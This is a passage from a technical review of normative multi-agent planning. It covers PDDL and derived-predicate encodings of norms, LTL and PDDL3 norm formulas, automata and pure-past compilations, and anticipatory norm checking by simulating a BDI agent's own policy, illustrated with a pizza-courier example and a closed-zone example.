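No plan can achieve this. Any route to G takes at least three moves, so the clock has passed 2 when the agent arrives. The ban is then active and nothing discharges it, so the planner has to reject the lawful detour as well as the short route.

Panagiotidi had noticed this problem in her earlier model. She begins the chapter by observing that some real norms are never discharged, and that a planner should be able to account for them without running into dead ends. With the strict goal, the planner runs into dead ends again. Her example avoids them because all its norms have a natural end. The traffic norms apply while the courier is driving, and the courier can end them by getting off the bike, an action that her simulated environment includes.

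She also offers a relaxed version, which requires only that no duties arising from violations are still pending. In her example, a borrower who doesn't return a library book has to pay its value. Paying is enough under the relaxed version, but under the strict version the borrower also has to return the book, because the original duty is still active. For the seven-place example, using the relaxed version means removing `(inactive)` from the goal, after which the planner can return either the detour or the short route with a payment.

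Her formula for the relaxed version instead requires every norm instance to be either inactive or violated at the end of the plan. An agent that reaches G by the detour fails this condition, because the ban is active and the agent is complying with it. An agent whose destination was Z2 could end there in violation, pay the fine, and satisfy the formula. The formula works for the library book but gives perverse results for any norm that stays in force indefinitely. A modeller who wants the relaxed version should follow the wording and put only the repair norms in the goal.

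### The number of norm instances

The zone norm has a single instance because it has no variables. Most norms do have variables, and a norm with k variables that each range over n objects has up to nᵏ instances.

The bus-lane norm, with variables for the person and the vehicle, has 40,000 possible instances in a town with 200 people and 200 vehicles. Each instance adds two stored facts and four derived ones, or 240,000 facts in total. If the norm also had a variable for the lane and the town had 200 lanes, there would be 8 million instances. Few of them would ever be active, because a person drives only one vehicle at a time, but the encoding provides predicates for all of them.

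Norms also add updates to every action. In the delivery example, each of the three ordinary norms adds four `when` lines, and each of the three repair norms adds two, because a repair norm cannot be broken and so needs no record of past violations. Every action therefore has 18 extra lines, and a `forall` in front of each line repeats it for every instance of the norm.

A norm's maintenance and discharge conditions can contain variables that its activation condition hasn't already filled in. The norm against driving the wrong way applies to a person and a vehicle, but checking it means looking for three streets that show the vehicle has made a forbidden turn. With 100 streets, the planner may have to consider a million combinations for each instance of the norm. Panagiotidi warns that planning slows down most when there are many such variables.

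Krzisch and Meneguzzi see this quantification as the method's main weakness. They argue that the number of combinations grows exponentially on larger problems, which makes the method feasible only for small ones. Their practical concern is justified, but the growth is exponential in the number of variables in the norm, which the modeller controls, and not in the number of objects. For a norm with two variables, doubling the number of people and vehicles quadruples the number of combinations.

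The number of possible combined states does grow exponentially with the number of instances. Each instance can be inactive, active or violated, so m instances can have up to 3ᵐ combined states, or 59,049 for ten instances. The number a planner encounters depends on the domain. In the seven-place example, the clock and the agent's position determine the state of the ban, so the planner encounters no more combinations than the routes produce.

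Krzisch and Meneguzzi were objecting to an earlier version of the encoding, which used a special action to check the norms at each intermediate state. One listing in the thesis, apparently left over from that version, shows how. The action for delivering a pizza requires two facts, `checked-norm` and `checked-norm-rep`, and deletes both, so the planner has to restore them before the next ordinary action. If restoring them takes two checking actions, a plan with three moves grows to about nine actions. Chapter 5 replaces the checks with derived predicates, which add no steps to the plan, but the objection still applies because the encoding still quantifies over instances.

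Krzisch and Meneguzzi also write that the planner can return only compliant plans and can't minimise violations when no compliant plan exists. But the version in the thesis can break a norm, add the repair to the plan, and choose the lowest-cost combination, so their claim is true of that version only if a violation followed by a repair counts as compliance.

### Could a modeller do without derived predicates?

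Panagiotidi notes that a modeller could remove the derived predicates by writing their definitions into the actions or by adding actions that compute their values. She cites Thiébaux and colleagues for the claim that this makes the domain description grow polynomially, but their results are less favourable in general.

How easily a translation can remove the rules depends on whether any of them is recursive, meaning that a predicate's definition refers back to the predicate itself. For example, block A is above block B if A is on top of B, or on top of something that is above B. Thiébaux and colleagues prove that no translation can remove recursive rules in general while keeping the growth of both the domain description and the plans polynomial. The proof assumes that the complexity classes EXPTIME and PSPACE are different, as most computer scientists believe. If no rule is recursive, a translation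 can remove the rules in polynomial time and leave the length of the plans essentially unchanged.

Panagiotidi's norm predicates are not themselves recursive. The definition of `active` refers to `prev-active`, a stored fact, so its dependence on the past doesn't make the rule recursive. A repair norm refers to the norm it repairs, but not the other way round. Her remark is therefore correct for her own encoding, as long as the norms' conditions contain no recursive predicates and no chain of repair norms loops back on itself. A norm that depended on whether one junction is reachable from another, for instance, could introduce recursion.

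Even without recursion, removing predicates by replacing each one with its definition can produce an exponentially large formula. The efficient translation requires a more careful construction.

Thiébaux and colleagues also compared a version of the planner FF that evaluates derived predicates internally with the original FF, which needed extra actions to compute the same values. The internal version was clearly faster on five of six types of blocksworld problem. When they instead substituted definitions into the four-action version of blocksworld, FF couldn't solve problems with more than four blocks, because its preparation stage couldn't handle expanding the quantifiers in the resulting actions. None of these problems involved norms, but the planner in Panagiotidi's experiments is a descendant of FF, so the results support her decision to keep the derived predicates rather than use checking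 actions, as the earlier version did.

### Running times with Metric-FF

Panagiotidi ran the encoding on Metric-FF, an extension of FF that handles numbers and costs. It searches forward from the initial state and estimates the remaining cost by solving a relaxed problem, in which actions never make a fact false. She reports seven configurations of the pizza-delivery problem, listed here from the smallest search to the largest:

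| Configuration | States evaluated | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 124 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 133 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 136 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 246 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 635 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 664 | 4.83 |

The text of the thesis gives the time as a second or less in every case, but this is true only of configuration 5. The times are still short enough for many uses, and Panagiotidi found them much shorter than those of her earlier planner, which was built on the TLPLAN system. Both planners returned the same plans with the same costs.

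The searches were small, with at most 664 states. A straight line fitted to the seven results gives a running time of about half a second plus about 7 milliseconds per state. The time per state includes both evaluating the norm predicates and estimating the remaining cost. Panagiotidi reports no run without norms, so the share of the time due to norms is unknown.

She expects the norms to enlarge the problem and add checks at every step, though she doesn't try to calculate the overhead in general. She also expects them to guide the search, because violations lead to repairs that add to the plan's cost and the planner prefers plans with a low total cost. The guidance is weaker than this suggests. At S, no fine is due, so `inactive-rep` is true. It can never become false in the relaxed problem, so the estimate for the route through the zone leaves out the fine. The fine can affect the estimate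 only after the search has reached the violation.

Panagiotidi chose A* search to ensure the lowest-cost plan. A* guarantees this only if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high, and Metric-FF's estimate can be. The agreement with the TLPLAN results is reassuring but doesn't prove that the plans were optimal. Metric-FF can also give up some plan quality for speed, which Panagiotidi considers essential for agents that must act in real time.

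The experiments don't test the objection about quantification, because they don't systematically increase the number of objects. The initial state printed in the thesis has one courier, one vehicle and two pizzas, so each traffic norm has a single instance. But the norm on prompt delivery identifies an address by a pair of streets, so the six streets in the printed state give 36 possible instances for two actual deliveries. With 100 streets there would be 10,000, even if the courier still had only two pizzas to deliver.

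## How can a norm be written as a condition on the whole plan?

A modeller can also write a norm as one formula that the plan's whole trajectory has to satisfy. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

| Operator | Notation | True in a state when |
|---|---|---|
| next | X f | f holds in the next state |
| always | G f | f holds in this state and every later one |
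| eventually | F f | f holds in this state or a later one |
| until | f U g | g holds in this state or a later one, and f holds in every state before that |

Computer scientists first used LTL for processes that never stop. Plans end, so planning researchers mostly use a finite version, LTLf, in which "later" means later in the same plan. A plan satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the plan's first state.

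The norm about the closed zone becomes:

G (clock ≥ 2 → not (at Z1 or at Z2))

On the short route, the condition inside G fails at Z2, where the clock reads 2, so the formula is false. The condition holds in all five states of the detour. The ban that Hübner and colleagues use on their grid has the same form, but with a second time limit that ends the ban at step 1,000.

If a siren replaced the clock, the formula would need a second G:

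G (siren → G not (at Z1 or at Z2))

The inner G keeps the ban in force after the siren stops. Panagiotidi's PDDL encoding needed the stored fact `prev-active` for this.

"Until" suits norms that end, but it is stricter than the everyday word. If an all-clear signal lifts the ban, the formula "not in the zone U all-clear" requires the signal to sound at some point. An agent that stays out of the zone and reaches G before the signal therefore doesn't satisfy it. The modeller has to also allow the agent to stay out of the zone for the rest of the plan without the signal sounding.

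### Seven patterns from PDDL3

PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, offers some common temporal formulas as ready-made operators. Krzisch and Meneguzzi use seven of them as norms, each expressing an obligation:

| Operator | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `at end φ` | φ holds in the final state | the car is parked |
| `always φ` | φ holds in every state | the driver is sober |
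| `sometime φ` | φ holds in at least one state | the agent visits D1 |
| `at-most-once φ` | φ holds in at most one state | the car is in the zone |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | a fined driver pays |
| `sometime-before φ ψ` | whenever φ holds, ψ held earlier | a driver at D2 has reported |
| `always-within t φ ψ` | whenever φ holds, ψ holds within t steps | a fined driver pays within five steps |

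Krzisch and Meneguzzi interpret `at-most-once` more narrowly than the standard definition. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the constraint as allowing φ to hold during at most one unbroken run of states. A car that drives from Z1 to Z2 and then leaves has been in the zone once by that definition, but under Krzisch and Meneguzzi's wording the trip is a violation because the car is in the zone in two states.

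The operators also take only single facts as φ and ψ, and they can't be nested. The norm about the closed zone combines a time with a place, so the modeller would have to define a predicate for the combination, such as `complied-with` from Panagiotidi's encoding, and write `(always (complied-with))`. The siren version has one "always" inside another, so none of the seven operators expresses it directly.

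### Violations that later actions can cure

Krzisch and Meneguzzi check these norms during a forward search from the initial state. Their method is based on uniform-cost search, which keeps a list of partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest cost so far. They preferred it to A* because A* needs an estimate of the remaining cost, and a good estimate would have to include future penalties.

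A planner can't always tell from a partial plan whether the finished plan will comply with a norm on the whole plan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi call a violation absolute if no continuation of the plan can restore compliance, as when the norm allows a fact to hold in only one state and it has already held in two. They call a violation current if ending the plan now would break the norm but a later action may still restore compliance. An agent that has to visit D1 at some time is in current violation until it gets there.

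A search for compliant plans discards a partial plan as soon as it contains an absolute violation. It keeps extending a plan with current violations, but won't accept it as a solution until the agent has cured them.

In a search for the cheapest plan, the planner charges the penalty for an absolute violation immediately. It charges for a current violation only when the plan reaches the goal, then puts the plan back on the list at its new cost. Suppose the ban on the zone carries a penalty of 0.4, a second norm requires a visit to D1 on pain of 0.8, and each action costs 1. The search then proceeds as follows:

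1. The short route costs 1 at Z1 and 2.4 at Z2, where the agent irrevocably breaks the ban.
2. It reaches G at a cost of 3.4. The agent has not visited D1, so the planner adds 0.8 and returns the plan to the list at 4.2.
3. The detour reaches G at a cost of 4 with no violations. It is now the cheapest plan on the list, so the planner returns it.

If the penalty for missing D1 were 0.5, the short route would win at 3.9.

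The search finds the lowest-cost plan because the recorded cost of a partial plan never exceeds the final cost of any plan that continues it. Once a complete plan with all its penalties included has the lowest cost on the list, no other plan can end up with a lower cost. Adding penalties for curable violations in advance would break this rule. Suppose a four-step plan fulfils a norm only at its last step, while a five-step plan fulfils it at its first. With a penalty of 3 added in advance, the four-step plan would have a cost of 6 after three steps, and the planner would return the five-step plan instead.

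The guarantee also depends on how the planner recognises duplicates. An agent can reach G by clock 4 either by taking the detour or by waiting at S for one step and then driving through the zone. The facts at clock 4 are the same either way, but only the detour visits D1. A planner that compares only the facts may discard the compliant plan as a duplicate. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the comparison includes the status of the norms, so an implementer has to make sure it does.

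A plan as a whole either satisfies or violates each of these norms, which suggests a single penalty however long the violation lasts, as with Panagiotidi's repair norms.

Krzisch and Meneguzzi tested the temporal norms with Naive Graphplan and their two forward planners. They left out the pruning version of Graphplan because a backward search would need a complicated record of when each norm starts and ends. In blocksworld, Naive Graphplan solved only the small problems, while the plots for the forward planners extend to about problem 160, both for compliant plans and for lowest-cost plans. Forward 2, which stores the status of the norms, was faster than Forward 1 on large problems. It also seemed to use more memory, but the measurements varied too much to be sure. For the drink-driving domain, they published results only for the search for plans that break a norm.

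These tests measure speed. Krzisch and Meneguzzi don't report which norms the lowest-cost plans broke, so the tests don't show how penalties change an agent's choices.

### A formula for the life of a norm

Panagiotidi examines such choices in chapter 4 of her thesis, using the planner that preceded her PDDL encoding. She rejected PDDL3 for two reasons. It has no "until", which she needed to say that a maintenance condition must hold from activation to discharge. It also can't express that a norm may come into force, end and be violated several times during one plan.

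She wrote a formula of her own instead. Let A, M, D and R be a norm's activation, maintenance, discharge and repair conditions, and let F≤t R mean that R holds within t steps. Leaving out the variables, a plan fulfils a norm instance if at least one of these lines is true:

1. G not A
2. not A U (A and (M U D))
3. not A U (A and (M U (not M and F≤t R)))

The norm never comes into force, or the agent complies until discharge, or the agent breaks the norm and repairs the violation in time.

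The formula considers only the first time an instance comes into force, so it doesn't meet her second objection to PDDL3 either. If a courier could end a traffic norm by getting off the bike and then get back on, the formula would ignore the second ride. Her example avoids the problem because it has no action for getting back on. She also dropped the return from "violated" to "active" that her original account of norms allowed, arguing that LTL can't express a lifecycle with such loops.

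For the closed zone, a planner that used this formula would reject the lawful detour and accept the unlawful short route if the agent pays a fine in time. Nothing discharges the closed-zone norm, so D is always false and line 2 can't be true. The detour therefore satisfies none of the three lines, while the short route satisfies line 3 once the fine is paid in time.

In her comparison with standard deontic logic, Panagiotidi uses "G M" as the discharge condition for norms that never end, meaning that the agent complies from that point on. With this change, the detour satisfies line 2.

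### Carrying the formula forward

Panagiotidi used TLPLAN, a forward planner by Bacchus and Kabanza that accepts temporal formulas as control rules. In each state, TLPLAN rewrites the formula into what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. This is called progression, and it follows a few rules:

- A plain condition becomes true or false, depending on the current state.
- X f becomes f.
- G f becomes "f now, and G f".
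- F f becomes "f now, or F f".
- f U g becomes "g now, or f now and f U g".

Here "f now" stands for the result of progressing f through the current state. In the siren example, the formula stays the same until the siren sounds, when it gains a second part, "G not in the zone". If the agent then enters the zone, the formula becomes false and TLPLAN drops the partial plan. The planner doesn't need to recheck earlier states, because the rewritten formula contains everything about them that still matters.

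Progression can show that a formula has become false, but not whether an "eventually" will come true. Panagiotidi therefore changed the planner so that, when a plan reaches the goal, any unfinished F, F≤t or U becomes false and any unfinished G becomes true. The planner accepts the plan only if the whole formula is then true. A duty the agent still has to perform thus counts against the plan, while a ban written with G counts as obeyed if the agent has kept to it until the end.

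### The pizza courier

Panagiotidi's test problem is set in the Eixample district of Barcelona. A courier on a motorbike has two pizzas to deliver, one on Casanova street and one on Urgell street. He rides from junction to junction at about 20, 40 or 60 km/h, and each delivery takes three minutes. The actions let him ride in either direction on any street, so traffic law is purely a matter of norms. There are three:

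- While riding, he must not go against the traffic. The fine is 30.
- While riding, he must keep to the speed limit. The fine is 30.
- He must deliver each pizza before its deadline. Being late costs 10 penalty points.

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost, where the three weights describe the courier's character:

cost = w₁(1 + minutes/30) + w₂(1 + points/10) + w₃(1 + fines/60)

Panagiotidi added the 1s so that each factor would count even when its value is zero. They don't affect the courier's choice, because they add the same amount to every plan.

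The table shows her seven experiments. She doesn't list the durations, but they follow from the costs.

| Run | Weights (time, points, fines) | Deadlines in minutes (Casanova, Urgell) | Norms broken | Cost | Duration in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 35, 29 | none | 3.62 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 21, 9 | none | 3.77 | 23 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 17, 9 | wrong way | 4.05 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 3 | 8, 14.5 | late | 6.62 | 18.5 |
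| 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 8, 10 | wrong way, speeding | 4.42 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 8, 1, 2 | 10, 7 | late, speeding | 16.87 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 13, 1, 2 | 10, 7 | all three | 24.42 | 12.5 |

Runs 2 and 3 differ only in the courier's deadline for reaching Casanova. In both, he goes to Urgell first. With 21 minutes, he takes the long, lawful route to Casanova, but with 17 he enters a street the wrong way.

In run 4, the courier keeps to the speed limit and arrives late because fines have a weight of 3. Speeding on the same route would save four minutes and meet both deadlines, but it would cost 6.98, against 6.62 for arriving late. If all the weights were 1, speeding would be the better choice, at a cost of 3.98 against 4.62.

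Runs 6 and 7 have the same deadlines. Panagiotidi explains that a courier who values time even more will speed and also ride the wrong way. Her cost formula doesn't support this when the weight on time is 13. Riding the wrong way saves two minutes, which lowers the cost by 13 × 2/30, or 0.87, but the fine raises it by 2 × 30/60, or 1. The plan from run 6 would cost 24.28 in run 7, less than the 24.42 of the plan the planner returned. Riding the wrong way is worthwhile only if the weight on time exceeds 15.

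The planner therefore failed to find the optimal plan in at least one of the seven runs. Metric-FF later returned the same plans, so it failed there too.

### Slow searches and broken norms

Most runs needed a search limit of more than 100,000 states, and some needed 1,000,000. They took up to five minutes, and some never finished. Panagiotidi could get results only by splitting the control rule into parts, running these separately and comparing the plans by hand, which may be why she missed the cheaper plan in run 7. Her later encoding needed far smaller searches on the same delivery problem.

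She ran TLPLAN without heuristics, because someone would have to design them for each new domain. The norm formula also does little to narrow the search. TLPLAN drops a partial plan only when the formula has become false, and a violation that the courier can still repair doesn't make it false. The planner therefore keeps exploring unlawful plans until the time limit for repair runs out.

Five of the planner's seven plans in the thesis break at least one norm. In runs 6 and 7, the courier couldn't meet both deadlines, and the planner still weighed one set of violations against another. These results contradict Krzisch and Meneguzzi, who object that this planner, like the PDDL encoding, returns only compliant plans.

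Like the PDDL encoding, the planner rejects every plan that leaves a violation unrepaired, even if no repair is possible. Krzisch and Meneguzzi's search would instead add the penalty to the plan's cost.

### Turning formulas into automata

A planner that can't read temporal formulas can still respect them if another program first translates each formula into a finite automaton. The automaton reads the trajectory one state at a time and changes its own state as it goes. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) describes it as a monitor, because the trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in an accepting state. For the siren ban, three states are enough:

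| Automaton state | Changes to | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| no ban yet | "ban" if the siren sounds while the agent is outside the zone, "broken" if it sounds while the agent is inside | yes |
| ban | "broken" if the agent enters the zone | yes |
| broken | nothing else | no |

The translator adds the automaton's state to the planning state as ordinary facts, makes every action update them, and adds to the goal the requirement that the automaton end in an accepting state. To keep the norm breakable, a modeller could leave that requirement out and penalise plans that end in "broken".

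In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton, which is always in exactly one state, grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula it comes from. Growth of the form 2^(2ⁿ) gives 65,536 states for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) draws on a family of formulas for infinite trajectories that make this growth unavoidable. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) presents a new translation with the same worst case, but notes that shrinking the intermediate automata can make the translation much faster in practice.

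De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) explain in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* that a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states, is enough for classical planning, where each action has only one possible outcome. The automaton's size is exponential in the length of the formula.

These bounds describe what happens as a single formula gets longer. Most norms in this literature have short formulas, so a large set of norms needs many small automata. The translator should keep them separate, because merging them multiplies their sizes.

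The PDDL3 operators are simple enough that a translator can avoid general automata. Mantenoglou and colleagues present two methods that run in polynomial time, provided the conditions don't nest quantifiers too deeply. Both add a few "monitoring atoms", facts that record, for example, whether ψ has already held. One of them, LiftedTCORE, also works out what must be true before an action for a condition to hold after it. With the clock written as separate facts, applying this method to `always` and the closed zone would produce the precondition from the earlier encoding, which lets the agent move into the zone only if the clock reads less than 1. It would do the same for a tow truck's actions and any others in the model, so the modeller wouldn't have to list the prohibited moves by hand.

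The two new methods, LiftedTCORE and LCC, also avoid grounding, the step of replacing an action's variables with every possible combination of objects. On 280 problems from planning-competition domains, the older compiler TCORE, which does ground, produced an average of about 21,000 actions per problem, while LiftedTCORE produced 7 and LCC produced 8.

The smaller descriptions did not lead to many more solved problems. Across seven domains, the planner LAMA solved 246 problems with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. LTL-C, which uses automata, can't handle two of those domains. On the other five, LAMA solved 158 of 200 problems with LTL-C and 173 with either LCC or TCORE, so the automata caused a modest loss.

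The compiled constraints are strict, so a planner never returns a plan that breaks one, which limits what this approach offers for norms. Mantenoglou and colleagues found that TCORE performed best on problems with hundreds of constraints, which matters for a norm with many instances.

### Norms about the past

A formula about the future is hard to monitor because the monitor has to allow for every way the plan might continue. Pure-past temporal logic avoids this by using formulas that depend only on what has already happened. It replaces "next" with "yesterday" (Y) and "until" with "since" (S), where f S g means that g held at some point and f has held ever since. The siren ban can then be checked at the end of the plan as the condition that, whenever the agent was in the zone, the siren had not yet sounded.

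De Giacomo and colleagues translate such formulas into PDDL without building an automaton. For each "yesterday" or "since" in the formula, they store one fact about the previous state. Derived predicates combine the stored facts with the present ones, and every action updates the stored facts through the same conditional effects. The number of new facts therefore grows only linearly with the size of the formula.

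Panagiotidi's encoding with `active` and `prev-active` has the same structure. In pure-past logic, her rule for `active` is:

active = (not D) S (A and not D)

Her later encoding therefore expresses norms as past-time formulas, although the thesis doesn't describe it that way. She also didn't need to give up loops in a norm's lifecycle. Pure-past logic and LTLf can express the same properties, so an LTLf formula for the looping lifecycle must exist. That formula might be extremely long, because the best known translations between the two logics can cause triply exponential growth. A modeller benefits from the past-time method only by writing the norm about the past from the start, which is natural for a rule such as "board only if you have paid".

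Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues used this idea to build a translator called Plan4Past, which adds no extra actions to the domain. They describe it in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, a later paper with the same main title. In their experiments, a classical planner generally performed better with Plan4Past than with existing translations of LTLf goals.

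## How does an agent check norms by simulating its own behaviour?

In anticipatory norm checking, the agent runs its own program in a model of the environment and checks the result for norm violations. All the encodings described so far give the norm to a planner instead.

Hübner and colleagues have the agent check norms before it commits to a goal. In their example, an agent's usual route crosses a zone that turns out to be closed. The developer could instead rewrite the program to treat the zone as occupied, but only after learning that the zone exists. The agent could learn from sanctions, but it would have to break the norm first, and the lesson would help only on later trips. It could also check each move just before making it, but by then it may have travelled a long way towards a road it can't use.

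### Anticipatory systems

The idea goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who in 1985 defined an anticipatory system as "a system containing a predictive model of itself and/or its environment". Such a system changes its present state in line with what the model predicts for a later time. Laaksolahti and Boman, in *Anticipatory Guidance of Plot*, quote Rosen's simplest design, which divides the possible states into desirable and undesirable regions. The system changes its behaviour only if the predicted trajectory enters the undesirable region, so that the real trajectory stays out of it. Laaksolahti and Boman note that the main concern is to avoid bad trajectories, whereas a search tries to find good ones.

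*Toward anticipatory agents* (Ekdahl, Astor and Davidsson, 1994) applied Rosen's idea to autonomous agents. It argued that causal reasoning alone is too limited a basis for an agent, and that predicted future states should guide the agent's present actions. It concluded that a full anticipatory agent raises "meta-linguistic" problems that would be very hard to solve, so it proposed a simpler architecture that combines quick reactions with deliberation.

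Davidsson developed the simpler version over the following decade. *Towards a Generic Anticipatory Agent Architecture for Mobile Robots* (Bouraqadi and Stinckwich, 2007) lists its five parts as sensors, effectors, a reactor, a world model and an anticipator. The reactor is a set of rules that turn the latest sensor readings into actions. *Autonomous Agents and the Concept of Concepts* (Davidsson, 1996) describes the anticipator as running the world model faster than real time. The anticipator modifies the reactor when the simulated agent reaches an undesired state.

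Davidsson (1997), in *Learning by linear anticipation in multi-agent systems*, explains that this limits search because the world model represents every agent, including the one doing the predicting, only by its reactor. The anticipator can then predict a single sequence of states one step at a time, checking each new state. In Davidsson's simulations, agents with an anticipator did better than the same agents without one. Davidsson (2003), in *A Framework for Preventive State Anticipation*, later placed this linear method within a wider family in which an agent adapts its behaviour to prevent a situation it foresees.

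Laaksolahti and Boman used the same approach with BDI agents. In their computer game, Kaktus, three teenage girls plan a party. The player plays one girl, and BDI agents control the others. An anticipator copies each agent's beliefs and goals, runs the copies ahead of the game, and looks for undesirable turns in the plot. The copies produce no screen output and don't wait for input, which saves so much time that Laaksolahti and Boman saw no need for simplified models of the agents.

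In one example, a character is about to gossip about a friend's secret love too early in the story. The anticipator can lower the friendship value between two characters so that the gossip plan no longer applies, delete the plan from the library, or give the character a more urgent goal. Each of these changes the agent from outside. Hübner and colleagues' agent also runs a copy of itself, but it does the check for itself and responds by choosing differently among the options it already has.

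### Four steps of anticipatory thinking

Hübner and colleagues organise their agent around four steps from Jones and Laird's theory of anticipatory thinking. They illustrate such thinking with someone who plans an afternoon walk, notices in the morning that it might rain later, and takes an umbrella.

| Step | On the walk | In the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initialising | decide that the afternoon is worth thinking about | start when a new goal arrives |
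| Imagining the future | foresee the rain | simulate the pursuit of the goal and check for violations |
| Prospective planning | think of ways to stay dry | search the existing options for a compliant course |
| Preparatory action | take the umbrella | adopt that course, or drop the goal |

Initialising is a separate step because looking ahead takes a lot of computation and an agent shouldn't do it all the time. Hübner and colleagues initialise the simulation when a BDI agent is deciding whether to commit to a new goal. Bouraqadi and Stinckwich instead use two timers in their search-and-rescue robots, one to trigger reactions and one to trigger predictions, so that the robot keeps looking ahead while it moves.

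### A model of the world, the agent and the norms

Besides ρ and v, which track the normative state, the simulation needs a model of the environment, e, and the agent policy, π. In the seven-place example, an environment state consists of a place and a clock reading, and the normative state is "no ban", "ban" or "violated":

| Function | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e(s, a) | the environment state after action a in state s | moving to Z1 from (S, 0) leads to (Z1, 1) |
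| π(s) | the agent's options in state s, in order of preference | at (S, 0): Z1, D1, wait |
| ρ(p, s) | the normative state that follows p when the environment reaches s | "no ban" and (Z2, 2) give "violated" |
| v(p) | whether p contains a violation | true for "violated" |

The agent policy π represents what the developer knew when writing the plans. It doesn't take the normative state as an input, because the developer wrote the plans without considering norms and the agent discovers the norms only at runtime. A new norm therefore changes ρ and v but not e or π. In the planning encodings, by contrast, every action needed additional effects, even in the version with derived predicates.

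Hübner and colleagues treat a normative state as an identifier and assume nothing about its internal structure, so any program that can work out violations from a series of environment states can supply ρ and v. But ρ receives only states, not actions. The simulation can therefore detect a violation of a norm against driving while drunk only if the resulting state shows that the agent drove.

They also define a function α, which returns true if a norm is active. Neither the simulation nor the algorithm that follows uses it. They use activation to explain that a course of action can be lawful either because the agent complies with a norm that is in force or because the norm is not in force when the agent acts.

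The method assumes that the environment is fully observable and deterministic, that it changes only through the agent's own actions, and that e describes it perfectly. If the environment is uncertain, predictions become less reliable the further ahead the agent looks.

### Running the first preferences

Hübner and colleagues call their simulation function `matrix`. It starts with a history that contains only the current pair of states, (s, p), and extends the history one action at a time, always using the agent's first preference. In pseudocode, with h for the history and g for the goal:

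```
simulate(g, h):
  (s, p) = last pair in h
  if v(p): return the empty history
  if s satisfies g: return h
  s' = e(s, first option in π(s))
  p' = ρ(p, s')
  return simulate(g, h + (s', p'))
```

An empty history means that the agent would break a norm on its way to the goal. Any other result is a complete trajectory that complies with the norms.

In the seven-place example, suppose the agent at S prefers to move to Z1, then to D1, then to wait. Everywhere else it prefers to move forward and has waiting as its second option. The first simulation is short:

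| Clock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | S | Z1 | Z2 |
| Normative state | no ban | no ban | violated |
| First preference | move to Z1 | move to Z2 | |

After two simulated actions, the function returns the empty history. It never examines the detour, because the agent wouldn't take it. The real agent is still at S, and its clock still reads 0.

The function tests for a violation before it tests for the goal, so reaching the goal in breach of a norm counts as a failure. It also tests the starting state. If an agent is already in the zone during the ban, the simulation fails at once for every goal, even leaving the zone.

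Hübner and colleagues define a goal as one particular environment state. When the state includes a clock, "at G" covers many states, one for each possible arrival time, so the pseudocode tests whether the state satisfies the goal.

The definition also gives the simulation no way to stop if the agent neither breaks a norm nor reaches its goal. An agent whose preferences take it back and forth between two cells would run the simulation forever. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) introduced this agent's forerunner, which treats a return to an earlier state as a problem in its own right. That test works on a plain map. If the state includes a clock, no state ever recurs, so the simulation needs a deadline or a timeout instead. The 2025 implementation has a timeout.

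The 2025 agent had no normative model. It could avoid a set of undesired states, which is enough for norms that forbid certain states outright. Its tests could cover the whole simulated history, but nothing before it. The 2026 agent starts each simulation from the current normative state, so it can take into account an evacuation order issued an hour earlier.

### Commit, search or drop

The simulation is the first part of a procedure that the agent runs when it receives a new goal:

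1. Build the policy π from the plan library.
2. Perceive the current environment state and the current normative state.
3. Simulate the first preferences. If they lead to the goal without a violation, commit to the goal and follow π.
4. Otherwise, search the options in π for other courses that reach the goal without a violation.
5. If the search finds none, drop the goal.
6. If it finds some, choose the best, turn it into a new policy, and commit to the goal.

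The search for alternatives is breadth-first, so it tries shorter courses of action before longer ones. At each state it branches only on the options in π, so it never considers an action that the developer's plans don't offer there. In the 2025 version, the search can stop before the goal, as soon as it reaches a state from which the agent can follow its first preferences to the end.

Hübner and colleagues write an alternative as a list of option numbers. For the agent at S, the search finds courses such as these:

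| Options chosen | Course | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | S, Z1, Z1 | violation at clock 2 | |
| 3, 1 | S, S, Z1 | violation at clock 2 | |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | S, D1, D2, D3, G | compliant | 5 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | S, S, D1, D2, D3, G | compliant | 8 |

The agent selects the compliant course with the lowest sum, (2, 1, 1, 1). It takes its second preference at S and its first preference at every later step, and reaches G at clock 4.

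The agent uses the sum to find the course that deviates least from its preferences, but the sum also increases with the number of actions. A course of n first choices has a sum of n, and each lower-ranked choice adds to that. Ten actions with one second choice have a sum of 11, while six actions with four second choices have a sum of 10. The agent would take the shorter course, although that course departs from the agent's preferences more often.

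This also lets an implementer end the search. Waiting at D1 any number of times is lawful, so the example has infinitely many compliant courses. But no course of five or more actions can have a sum below 5, so once the search has found (2, 1, 1, 1), it can skip longer ones.

### Waiting for a ban to end

Now suppose the ban holds only while the clock reads less than 2, and roadworks have closed the detour. The agent at S has two options left, moving to Z1 and waiting. Its first preference takes it into Z1 at clock 1, while the ban is in force, so the simulation fails after one action. The search then finds that waiting once is enough:

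| Clock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | S | S | Z1 | Z2 | G |
| Option chosen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Ban in force? | yes | yes | no | no | no |

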